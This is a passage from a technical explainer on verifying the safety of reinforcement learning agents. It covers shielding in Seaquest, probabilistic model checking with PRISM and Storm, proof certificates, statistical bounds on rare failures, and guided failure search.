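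Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method in Seaquest with sticky actions and five seeds. Their other property combines three rules: surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. The table gives average scores and violations per 10,000 steps:

| Method | Score, three rules | Violations, three rules | Score, 30-step limit | Violations, 30-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
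| DreamerV3, no shield | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

For the 30-step limit, RECREG reduced violations by 86%. For the three rules it reduced them by only 16%, and with five seeds a difference that small could be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the three rules largely coincide with good play, so the unshielded agent already follows them fairly well. AMBS had lower scores and slightly fewer violations than RECREG in both tests, but these differences could also be due to chance. At 4.4 violations per 10,000 steps, an agent with RECREG would still break one of the three rules about twice in five minutes.

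The mathematical guarantee is stronger than these results but does not apply to them. Under the guarantee, the shield has a risk budget for every step. If the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the shield can calculate the risk correctly, and the budgets add up to no more than ε, then the probability of failure over the whole episode is at most ε. In Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli used a budget of 0.01 per step and episodes of up to 27,000 steps. Over the longest episodes, the budgets add up to 270, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the theorem does not limit the failure probability. They note that choosing the budget freely sacrifices the formal guarantee.

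If every step were allowed the same risk, keeping the risk over a full episode below 1% would limit each step to about 0.00004%. The program estimates risk from 512 simulated futures, so the smallest nonzero risk it can estimate is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. Even with a perfect model of the game, its estimates could not show whether an action met the per-step limit.

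## Computing failure probabilities from a model

Giacobbe and Kroening ran every possible episode for no-op starts, but nobody could do the same for sticky actions. A tester who has a written model of the environment, with all its transition probabilities, can instead calculate the failure probability without running any episodes.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process leaves open which action the agent takes. Fixing the policy π settles that and turns the process into a Markov chain, in which every state has a single probability distribution over next states:

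P_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

Gross and Spieker (2024) give a small example in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In state A, an agent picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2. None of its other choices lead to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

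A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can then compute the chance of reaching an unsafe state. It lists every state that the policy can reach, marks the unsafe ones and applies a recurrence. Let Fₙ(s) be the probability of entering an unsafe state within n steps from s:

- Fₙ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- Fₙ(s) = 0 if s is safe and n = 0
- Fₙ(s) = Σ P_π(s′ | s) · Fₙ₋₁(s′) otherwise, summed over all next states s′

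Each round uses every transition once, so the work grows with the number of transitions and steps, while the number of episodes can grow exponentially. If there is no time limit, the program repeats the rounds until the values barely change. These values approach the true probability from below, so stopping too early understates the risk. Some model checkers therefore run a second calculation that starts from 1 and comes down, and the true value lies between the two (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*).

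Testers usually write the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example:

P≤0.01 [ ◇≤4500 unsafe ]

The diamond means "eventually", here within 4,500 steps. The whole formula means that the probability of entering an unsafe state within 4,500 steps is at most 1%. Replacing 0.01 with 0 gives the worst-case claim for the same period.

### Stopping before a ledge

Suppose an agent walks towards a ledge at one cell per frame. When k free cells are left, it selects "stop" and keeps selecting it. On each frame, sticky actions repeat the move with probability σ until a stop takes effect, after which the agent stays where it is. The agent falls only if the move is repeated k + 1 times in a row, because the first k repeats use up the free cells and the next one takes it over the edge.

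The Markov chain needs a state for each number of free cells while the agent is still walking, plus "stopped" and "fallen". If F(n) is the probability of a fall with n free cells left, the recurrence gives

F(0) = σ · 1 + (1 − σ) · 0 = σ

F(n) = σ · F(n − 1) + (1 − σ) · 0

and therefore F(k) = σᵏ⁺¹. With σ = 0.25 and k = 2, the risk is 1/64, or about 1.6% per approach. If the agent approaches a ledge 100 times, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 79%. To bring that below 1%, the agent would have to select "stop" with six free cells left.

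#### Four readings of the same noise

A tester can treat the noise in this example in at least four ways. For an agent that selects "stop" with two free cells left, the results are:

- Without noise, the agent is safe.
- If the noise can add at most two frames of movement, the agent is still safe, because it stops on the last free cell.
- If the environment may repeat the move any number of times, the agent is unsafe. The same is true for every k, so an agent that stops 60 cells early also fails.
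- With the stated probabilities, the agent falls in 1 of 64 approaches.

Which of these readings is accurate depends on the controls in deployment:

| Controls in deployment | Actual risk per approach | No noise | At most two extra frames | Any repetition | Repeats with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond at once | 0 | Correct | Correct | Overstates | Overstates |
| Repeat independently with probability 0.25 | 1/64 | Understates | Understates | Correct that a fall is possible, but gives no probability | Correct |
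| Always respond three frames late | 1 | Understates | Understates | Correct | Understates 64-fold |

The last row shows that adding probabilities to a test does not always make it more cautious. The figure of 1/64 also depends on the draws being independent. Suppose that after a motor first repeats a command, each further repeat has probability 0.9. The first repeat still has probability 0.25, but the risk rises to 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20%. A tester who measured only how often the first repeat occurs would miss this increase. If the distribution of delays is unknown but the hardware has a guaranteed maximum delay, a worst-case check using that maximum is the better choice.

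### Policies that choose at random

Randomness in the policy raises a similar question. Gross and Spieker trained agents whose networks output a probability for each action, then used Storm to check them in three ways. The first check followed only the most likely action in each state. The second averaged over the policy's random choices, using the formula for the Markov chain above. The third ignored the policy and allowed any action, so the model checker could pick whichever actions made the event most likely.

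They used simplified versions of two Atari games, Freeway and Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. In their third environment, Avoidance, the agent must keep clear of two moving obstacles on a grid. The probabilities were:

| Event | Most likely action only | Averaged over the policy's choices | Any action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
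| Crazy Climber: collide eventually | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collide in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The last column describes the games more than the agents. In Avoidance, some way of playing makes a collision certain, but the trained agent collides with probability 0.84. In Freeway, the event is a success, so allowing any action gives the best case, which is 1.0. A tester who took that figure as the agent's result would overlook a 30% chance of not getting across.

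The two results for Crazy Climber are both correct, but they apply to different agents. A deployed version that always takes the most likely action never collides in this model, while one that samples its actions is certain to collide eventually. The property has no time limit, so a probability of 1.0 doesn't mean that a collision comes soon. If a climb could go on forever, even a 0.1% chance of a fatal move per level would make a collision certain. The agent scored an average of 76 points late in training, at one point per level, so it probably survives for a while, and checking a property with a step limit would show how long.

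Averaging is also the only useful treatment for an ε-greedy agent, because it takes into account how rarely the agent makes a random move.

### Grouping states and bounding the risk

The method of Gross and Spieker works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's action probabilities in each state. But it needs a finite list of states and an agent without memory. In robotics and driving, positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and no program can list them all.

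Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by grouping states into boxes. Each box covers a range of values for every variable, such as a pole's angle and its speed. Their program, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. It calculates bounds on the network's output over a whole box. If the bounds show that the agent takes the same action everywhere in the box, it keeps the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again.
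2. It calculates a new box that contains every state the action could lead to, for each possible fault in the controls.
3. It repeats this up to the time limit and finds the highest probability of reaching a box that contains an unsafe state.

The result is an upper bound on the true failure probability, which may be much lower. A box can contain states that the agent would never reach, and the calculation assumes the worst part of the box at each step, even if no real episode passes through all of those parts.

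The 2020 experiments used "sticky" actions, but their environment executed the *chosen* action twice with probability 0.2, whereas the ALE repeats the *previous* one. This difference can determine whether an agent is safe at the ledge. An agent that selects "stop" whenever two or fewer free cells are left is safe under the 2020 version, because a doubled move with three free cells left still leaves one, and a doubled stop does nothing. Under the ALE's version, the same agent falls in 1 of 64 approaches.

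In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The probability of an action can vary within a group of states, so the model stores a lower and an upper limit for it. They also tried shapes other than boxes for the groups. In a cruise-control task, in which a car must not run into the one ahead, the upper bound on the failure probability ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape and how finely the states were grouped. The lowest bound took 152 minutes to compute and the highest took 29.

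A high upper bound on the failure probability is no evidence that an agent is dangerous, because the bound may be loose. In one task, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle. A calculation using boxes took 30 minutes and gave an upper bound of 0.63. Repeating it with octagons and otherwise identical settings took 33 minutes and gave a bound of 0, which proves that no failure is possible within 20 steps.

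The largest models in these three papers were:

| Work | Task | States or groups of states | Time limit of the property | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Balancing a pendulum | About 225,000 | 7 steps | About 50 minutes |
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Balancing a pole on a cart | About 75,000 | 7 steps | About 30 minutes |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Bouncing ball | 23,337 | 20 steps | 91 minutes |
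| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Cruise control | 24,184 | 7 steps | 176 minutes |
| Gross and Spieker | Simplified Freeway | 496 | None | 11 seconds |
| Gross and Spieker | Simplified Crazy Climber | 40,960 | None | 22 minutes |
| Gross and Spieker | Avoidance | 15,625 | Under 100 steps | 22 minutes |

The short time limits are a serious restriction. The pole-balancing agent trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a guarantee for seven steps covers less than 1% of a full episode. In Crazy Climber, querying the network probably took most of the computing time, since building and checking the model without the network, and with every action allowed, took 0.4 seconds.

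### Single decisions and whole episodes

Many verification tools avoid modelling the environment by checking one decision at a time, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the tool checks that the network never selects "forward" for any sensor reading within a given margin of error. Standard tools for verifying neural networks can do this, although the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Step-wise verification is by far more mature than multi-step verification, which covers what happens over time. Only three of the methods in Marzari and colleagues' 2026 comparison are multi-step.

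A step-wise check can miss the risk that sticky actions create. The rule for the ledge agent might be that it must never select "move" with two or fewer free cells left. The agent follows this rule in every state and passes the check, but it still has a 79% chance of falling at least once in 100 approaches, because the environment sometimes repeats the previous "move" instead of executing the action the agent selected.

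Multi-step verification remains difficult. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for it, which makes methods hard to compare. Most methods require the tester to know the environment's dynamics or approximate them accurately. According to their survey, worst-case methods either miss rare events over long episodes or greatly overstate them. In the ledge example, a worst-case analysis misses the fall if it limits the noise to two extra frames, and rates every agent unsafe if it allows any amount of repetition.

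An agent with a recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its decisions depend on the history as well as the current observation. Verification tools usually include hidden states that no real history can produce, so they may report failures that could never occur. Ruling out these false alarms is an open problem.

### Certificates

A model checker is a complicated program, and an error in it could make an unsafe agent look safe. One remedy is a certificate, a set of numbers that proves the result and is much easier to check than to find.

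Chatterjee and colleagues compute an upper bound on the failure probability using a list that assigns a value x(s) between 0 and 1 to every state s. Unsafe states must have the value 1. For every other state, the checker confirms that the average value of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, is at most x(s). If every state passes, the failure probability from s is at most x(s), because the recurrence starts from values no higher than x and no round can raise them above x.

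At the ledge, someone might claim that the risk is at most 2%, with these values as proof:

| State | Claimed value | Average over next states | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 1 | Not needed | Yes |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Walking, no free cells | 0.3 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | Yes |
| Walking, one free cell | 0.08 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | Yes |
| Walking, two free cells | 0.02 | 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 | Yes |

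Anyone can confirm the 2% from this table without trusting the program that produced it. However, a small rounding error can make the certificate invalid. The exact values for one and two free cells are 0.0625 and 0.015625, and rounding the second down to 0.0156 is enough to fail the check. In the experiments, ordinary computer arithmetic produced many invalid certificates because of similar rounding errors. Rounding in the safe direction and using a slower, smoother calculation produced more valid ones.

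Chatterjee and colleagues proved their method correct in Isabelle/HOL, software for writing machine-checked proofs, and generated a checking program from the proof. Their two best algorithms together solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out above 10 million. The proof does not cover the step that builds the model from its description, or whether that description matches the real environment.

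#### Certificates for continuous systems

If the states are continuous, the certificate has to be a function instead of a list. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a nonnegative function V that is at most 1 in every starting state, is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the agent reaches its goal. The agent can reach an unsafe state only if V climbs from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ), and because V falls on average, the probability of that is at most 1 − ρ. The agent therefore reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least ρ.

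The exact values at the ledge have nearly this form. Multiplied by 64, they are 1 with two free cells, 4 with one, 16 with none and 64 after a fall. Their average stays the same from one step to the next instead of decreasing, which is enough to limit the risk of a fall to 1/64 when starting with two free cells.

Badings and colleagues train a neural network to serve as V. A verifier divides the state space into small cells, tests one point in each, and extends the result to the rest of the cell using a limit on how fast the functions involved can change. Where a condition fails, the verifier makes the cells smaller or returns the failure to training. For a guarantee of 99.9999%, V must reach one million in unsafe states, which makes it steep and hard to verify. Their main improvement is to train the network on the logarithm of V, which only has to reach about 14.

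With this change, they proved 99.9999% for four tasks with two state variables, in less than three minutes on average. In a preliminary test with four variables, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in 5 of 10 runs. Training also adjusts the policy while searching for a certificate, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted agent, not the original one.

More recent work extends the use of certificates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers training a controller together with its certificate for systems that change continuously in time. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after the system has changed. A change in the noise setting can make this necessary. If σ at the ledge rises from 0.25 to 0.3, the certificate in the table above no longer passes, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is more than 0.08.

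Reinforcement learning may already produce part of what a certificate needs. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, the expected future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this function can be converted directly into a certificate if the rewards are suitable and the agent reaches the rewarded states quickly enough on average. The result covers only properties that hold with probability 1, so it could not certify the ledge agent's 98.4% chance of stopping in time. The paper tests the method on small gridworlds, where the value function can be calculated by solving equations. It is not yet known whether a trained network's estimates would be accurate enough.

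### Why a game in an emulator is different

None of these methods works directly on an Atari game. They need the transition probabilities, or equations for the dynamics, in a form that a program can analyse, but an emulator only returns the next state for one state and one action at a time. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists similar requirements for other methods. For example, one that groups states by logical conditions needs a formal model of the task, access to the network's weights and conditions chosen by hand. Another doesn't need the dynamics, but it only checks single decisions.

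A tester could try to build the Markov chain from the emulator by saving each state and running every possible outcome. At a frame skip of 4, sticky actions allow five outcomes each time the agent changes its action. Ten changes in a row, which take two-thirds of a second of play, could therefore lead to 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, different states. The certificate software usually ran out of time at roughly that size. The real number of states may be smaller, because many outcomes may lead to the same state.

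The alternative is to write a simpler model by hand. Gross and Spieker's version of Freeway has fewer pixels, places the chicken in the middle column and ends the episode when a car hits it. The 70% chance of crossing is exact for that model and an agent trained in it, but it is not a bound for the original game, because nobody has shown that the model includes everything that can happen there. Results from Bacci and Parker's groups of states do apply to the system they represent, since each group contains every state that could follow, but constructing the groups requires equations for the dynamics.

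*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn a model that a verifier can analyse. This approach would require only a simulator. The verifier would also track how far the model can be trusted in each part of the environment. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts there. The verifier would have to mark that route as uncertified. The proposal is still a research agenda, and current estimates of a model's error often assume that the agent has already explored every state.

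## Estimating and searching for rare failures

An emulator's transition probabilities are hidden, but a tester can run as many episodes as time allows. In statistical model checking, the tester draws independent episodes from the test setting, counts the failures and uses the count to bound the failure probability. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling can handle models with billions of states, because the program runs episodes without listing the states. However, the bound holds only with a certain confidence. At 95% confidence, a tester who repeated the whole procedure many times would get a correct bound at least 95% of the time.

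### How much a clean test shows

In a safety test, the number of failures is often zero. If every episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can reject any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 clean episodes, the bound is 9.5%. An agent that fails in almost one episode out of ten would pass such a test 5% of the time. For larger tests the bound is close to 3/n, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many episodes:

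| Claim about the failure probability | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Playing 29,956 five-minute episodes takes 104 days on a physical machine, but an emulator can run them faster. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to show that the probability of a crash is below one in 100 million per mile, which takes about 300 million crash-free miles at 95% confidence.

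The table applies only when no episode fails. A test that allows one failure needs 473 episodes to support a bound of 1%, and a test that allows two needs 628.

Giacobbe and Kroening's check also produced 30 clean episodes for some agents and properties, but those were all the possible episodes, so the failure probability in that setting is exactly zero. The 9.5% figure applies when the 30 episodes are a random sample from a much larger set, as they would be with sticky actions. Readers can't tell which case applies from a test report that mentions only "30 clean episodes".

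### Unreliable confidence intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the reasoning above to any number of failed episodes, and *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends it. The interval is sound, meaning that it contains the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that probability is. For 30 clean episodes, its usual two-sided form gives an upper limit of 11.6%, which is higher than the earlier 9.5% because the method divides the permitted 5% error between the upper and lower ends.

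The Wald interval, which appears in most textbooks, is the observed failure rate plus or minus about two standard errors. If the sample contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if 30 episodes without a failure were enough to prove perfect safety.

Budde and colleagues tested the same kind of interval on a small model in which the average depends on an outcome that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. After 500 runs, intervals that should have been correct 95% of the time were correct only about 39% of the time. The rare outcome also has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 runs, so the intervals were probably wrong whenever it was missing from the sample.

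Many tools use unsound methods by default. Budde and colleagues found ten tools that choose the number of runs based on a precision set by the user, and only two of them used a sound method for probabilities. Of eight tools that work with a fixed number of runs, five used one. The model checker PRISM used an unsound method in both modes.

A sound method can still require more runs than necessary. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701. After 30 episodes without a failure, the Okamoto bound still allows a failure probability of up to 25%. An estimate to within one percentage point is also of little use if the failure probability is around one in 10,000. For rare failures, testers should ask for an upper limit on the failure probability or a precision relative to it.

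### Deciding when to stop

The sample sizes above assume that the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 episodes to show a failure probability below 1%, and one of them fails. The tester might continue to 473 episodes, where one failure is acceptable, and then to 628 if another occurs. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of episodes has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first stage, but a 7.6% chance if one extension is allowed and 9.3% if two are, nearly double the permitted 5%.

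Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that if testing may continue indefinitely, some stopping rules guarantee that certain standard confidence intervals will exclude the true value when the tester stops. They also found that most earlier work on Markov decision processes with unknown probabilities reused its full error allowance every time it recalculated the intervals, which invalidates the proofs.

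Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, are all correct, however long the series becomes. A tester can then look at the result after every episode and stop at any point. Their program needed, on average, a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. That figure applies to programs that estimate every transition probability separately, so it may not hold for a tester who simply counts failures.

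Testing many agents creates a similar problem. If 20 agents that each fail in 1% of episodes take the 299-episode test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. D'Argenio and colleagues describe two corrections:

- The Šidák correction raises the confidence for each of m independent tests to 0.95^(1/m). For 20 agents this is 99.74%, which takes 594 clean episodes per agent.
- The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of tests. For 20 agents it takes 597 clean episodes each, and it remains valid when the tests share episodes.

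The second correction suits a tester who checks several safety properties on the same runs. Giacobbe and Kroening examined 301 combinations of agent and property. A sampled test of that many combinations would need 866 clean episodes for each one to support a bound of 1% for all of them at once.

### Repeated episodes and false precision

Suppose a tester runs a deterministic agent 1,000 times with no-op starts, drawing each delay at random from 0 to 30 frames, and sees no failure. The formula gives a bound of 0.3%, but the 1,000 runs contain at most 31 distinct episodes.

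The bound of 0.3% is true for that exact setting, but weaker than it needs to be. A thousand draws almost certainly include all 31 delays, so the failure probability is zero, and one run at each delay would have been enough to show this. The bound is far too strong for any wider setting. If the 31 starts were a random sample from a wider range, the bound would be 9.2%. Even that is hard to justify, because delays of up to half a second are not a random sample of the situations an agent may meet.

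Random draws also cover a short list inefficiently. Thirty draws from 31 delays include about 19 different ones on average, and they miss any particular delay 37% of the time. If exactly one delay leads to a failure, the failure probability is 1/31, or 3.2%. A thousand random runs would estimate this probability with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, while running each delay once gives it exactly.

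A tester can detect repeated episodes by storing a short fingerprint of each episode's state sequence and counting the distinct fingerprints. With sticky actions, nearly all of the 1,000 fingerprints will differ if the agent changes its action often. Those differences may have no bearing on safety, like the differences in car colour.

### Starts, noise during play and training

Episodes are independent only if everything that varies, including the start, is drawn afresh each time. Uesato and colleagues split this randomness into the starting conditions x, which the tester can choose, and the remaining randomness in the environment and the agent, which the tester neither chooses nor observes. An agent starting from x fails with probability f(x), and the overall failure probability is the average of f(x) over all starts.

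Suppose that 1% of random starts always lead to a failure and the rest never do. A test with ten runs from each of 100 starts then gives only 100 independent results, because all ten runs from a start end the same way. It misses the problem 37% of the time. A test with 1,000 separate starts, run once each, would miss it about once in 23,000 attempts. If the failure probability were the same from every start, repeating starts would lose nothing. Testers who don't know which case applies should draw a new start for every run.

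Training adds variation that no number of episodes with a single network can measure. Nagarajan and colleagues trained groups of five DQN agents in Breakout and let one source of randomness vary within each group. They then tested the agents under matched conditions, so that differences in score came from the networks:

| What varied between the five training runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
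|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Order of calculations on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12% |
| Random actions during exploration | 126.9 | 17% |
| Selection of training examples | 132.8 | 7% |
| Initial weights of the network | 108.6 | 44% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 38% |

Five networks per group give only a rough measure of spread, and the sticky-action group also learned a harder game. But even tiny differences in the arithmetic led to clearly different agents, because each difference changes what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from.

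Failure probabilities can vary even more. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two simulators. In the driving simulator, the expected number of episodes before a failure ranged from 200 to 2,700.

A failure-rate bound from 29,956 episodes without a failure no longer holds once the developer retrains the agent. A claim about the training method requires a sample of several trained networks, and that sample is usually tiny. Even if five networks are all safe, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an unsafe one.

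### Statistical model checking of neural networks

Gros and colleagues used sampling to check neural networks in Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which a car on a grid must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. At each step, the chosen acceleration may fail to take effect, as it might on a slippery road. The network picks the action in each state, and a formal model of the task supplies the random result, according to Mazouni and colleagues. The project's summary, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes the network as a black box, so the method needs no access to its weights.

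The researchers used heat maps of the results to show where on the track a network was unsafe. Some networks were highly unsafe even though the usual measures of training progress did not reveal this. On smaller tracks, the researchers could also remove the network and calculate the best possible result exactly. Comparing that result with the network's separates the risk any driver would face on a slippery track from the risk caused by the network.

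The current software requires a formal model that it can run. For an Atari game, the emulator could replace the model, but the tester could no longer compare the agent being tested with the best possible agent.

Sampling alone also can't guarantee a safety property that has no time limit. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. Heads will eventually come up if its probability is above zero, however small, but a finite run of tails can't show whether the probability is zero. A guarantee without a time limit therefore requires knowing more, for example which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. Sticky actions at 0.25 provide such a minimum, because each outcome of a draw has probability 0.25 or 0.75. For other noise, it is safest to limit the claim to a stated duration, such as five minutes.

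### Scenario optimisation

Counting failures shows how often an agent fails, but not which states are dangerous. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) tries to estimate both from 1,000 sampled episodes. The paper uses two standard tasks: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Ant, where it controls a simulated four-legged body.

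A neural network compresses each screen into a short list of numbers. The program then fits two boundaries, one strict and one loose, around the states it classifies as safe, and counts the sampled episodes that violate them. Scenario optimisation turns these counts into limits on the probability of a violation in future episodes. Because the program fitted the boundaries to the same episodes, the limits depend on the number of adjustable parameters as well as the number of violations.

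With an error allowance of 0.1%, the method placed the violation probability in CartPole between 21% and 48%. Prashant and Easwaran then trained the agent further, concentrating on states between the two boundaries, and the range narrowed to 10–15%. The same approach narrowed the range in Ant from 11–41% to 9–18%. When they used further ordinary training instead, the ranges were 21–43% in CartPole and 20–45% in Ant.

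Simple counting can estimate the overall failure probability about as precisely as this method. If 120 of 1,000 episodes failed, a 99.9% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 16%. The method's main contribution is the boundaries, which help identify states that need more training.

With no violations and one adjustable parameter, the paper's short formula for the limits gives a limit of 0. The theorem it comes from requires 0.7%, the same as the zero-failure formula at that confidence, so testers should use the theorem instead.

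The guarantee assumes that every starting state is safe, that the strict region lies inside the generous one, and that the sampled episodes have the same distribution as those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call the last assumption trivial, but a different frame skip or kind of noise in deployment would violate it.

### Conformal reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, work with a learned model of the environment and measure how wrong its predictions are. The method combines two techniques. Conformal prediction compares predictions with real data and finds an error margin large enough to cover a chosen share of cases. Reachability analysis then checks whether any state within that margin is unsafe. The procedure is:

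1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Compare its predictions with 1,000 real episodes, and choose margins that contain the entire true path in at least 90% of cases.
3. Take 2,000 new starting states. For each, predict the path and check whether the region within the margins avoids every unsafe state.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the probability that the agent stays safe for K steps.

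If V of the N new starts pass the check, the bound is

P(safe) ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Here α is the share of paths that may leave the margins, and δ is the error allowed for the sample of starts. Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every start passes, the lower bound on the probability of safety is only (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. So even for a perfectly safe agent, the method can only show that the failure probability is at most about 17%. By comparison, 2,000 episodes without a failure in the real environment would support a failure probability below 0.15%.

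The method helps most during training, when the program can adjust the policy until the predicted regions avoid unsafe states. In CartPole, it produced an agent with a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the competing training methods did so beyond 20. In two drone tasks, some competing agents also had long guarantees, but they achieved them by hovering almost in place and collected very little reward.

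The theorem assumes that the starts are independent draws from the deployment distribution and that the tester keeps them separate from the episodes used to set the margins. It also assumes that the 90% coverage holds from every individual start. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so the margins could hold for almost all starts but fail for one dangerous group. If coverage holds only on average, the tester can subtract 0.1 from the share of safe starts instead of multiplying by 0.9, which changes the bound very little when nearly all starts pass. The margins also depend on the policy, so the tester has to measure them again if training continues after step 2.

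### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, most randomly sampled episodes contain none. A guided search instead treats the random choices as inputs and looks for values that make the agent fail. In an Atari game, these inputs could be the length of the no-op start or the result of each sticky-action draw.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A second learning program chooses the random outcomes during an episode and receives a reward if the agent fails. It also receives a penalty for each outcome, equal to the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the lowest total penalty is the most probable. At the ledge from the previous section, each repeated move adds a penalty of −ln 0.25, or 1.39. An agent that selects "stop" with two free cells left falls after three repeats,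 for a total penalty of 4.16, which corresponds to a probability of 1/64.

Other searches use genetic algorithms, which, as Mazouni and colleagues describe, treat each test case as a member of a population. The program runs the agent on every test case and scores the results, for instance by how close the agent came to a collision. It keeps the most promising cases, combines parts of them, makes small random changes and repeats the process. With sticky actions, it might join the first half of one sequence of draws to the second half of another. If the results record only "failed" or "safe", the search can't identify near misses to improve on, so it has almost nothing to guide it until the first failure appears.

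Uesato and colleagues faced this difficulty with a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, and the training records contained the starting pose for each fall. The researchers trained a network on these records to predict the probability of a fall from a given starting pose. Their search draws a batch of random starting poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls.

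They also tested the method on a driving simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The table gives the median across five agents, with the range in brackets. The times for the guided method include training the predictor.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes until a failure, random search | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
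| Episodes until a failure, guided search | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Time, random search | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

A random search would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the typical humanoid agent fall even once, more than it took to train the agent. A shorter test would often suggest that the agent never falls.

A simpler method replays the starting conditions that led to failures during training. It usually found a fall sooner than random search, but for one humanoid agent it never found any. That agent had learned to handle those starting conditions but could still fall from others. The guided search has a related weakness, because it assumes that the final agent fails in much the same ways as its earlier versions. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may direct the search away from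 it.

Any failure that a search finds disproves the worst-case claim, provided that the chosen outcomes can occur in the setting. It doesn't show how often failures occur, only that the failure probability is at least the probability of the failure found, which is often tiny. A search that finds failures in 90% of its episodes may simply be good at finding them.

### Importance sampling

A tester can recover the true frequency by weighting each failure. Importance sampling deliberately runs episodes under altered probabilities, then multiplies each failure by

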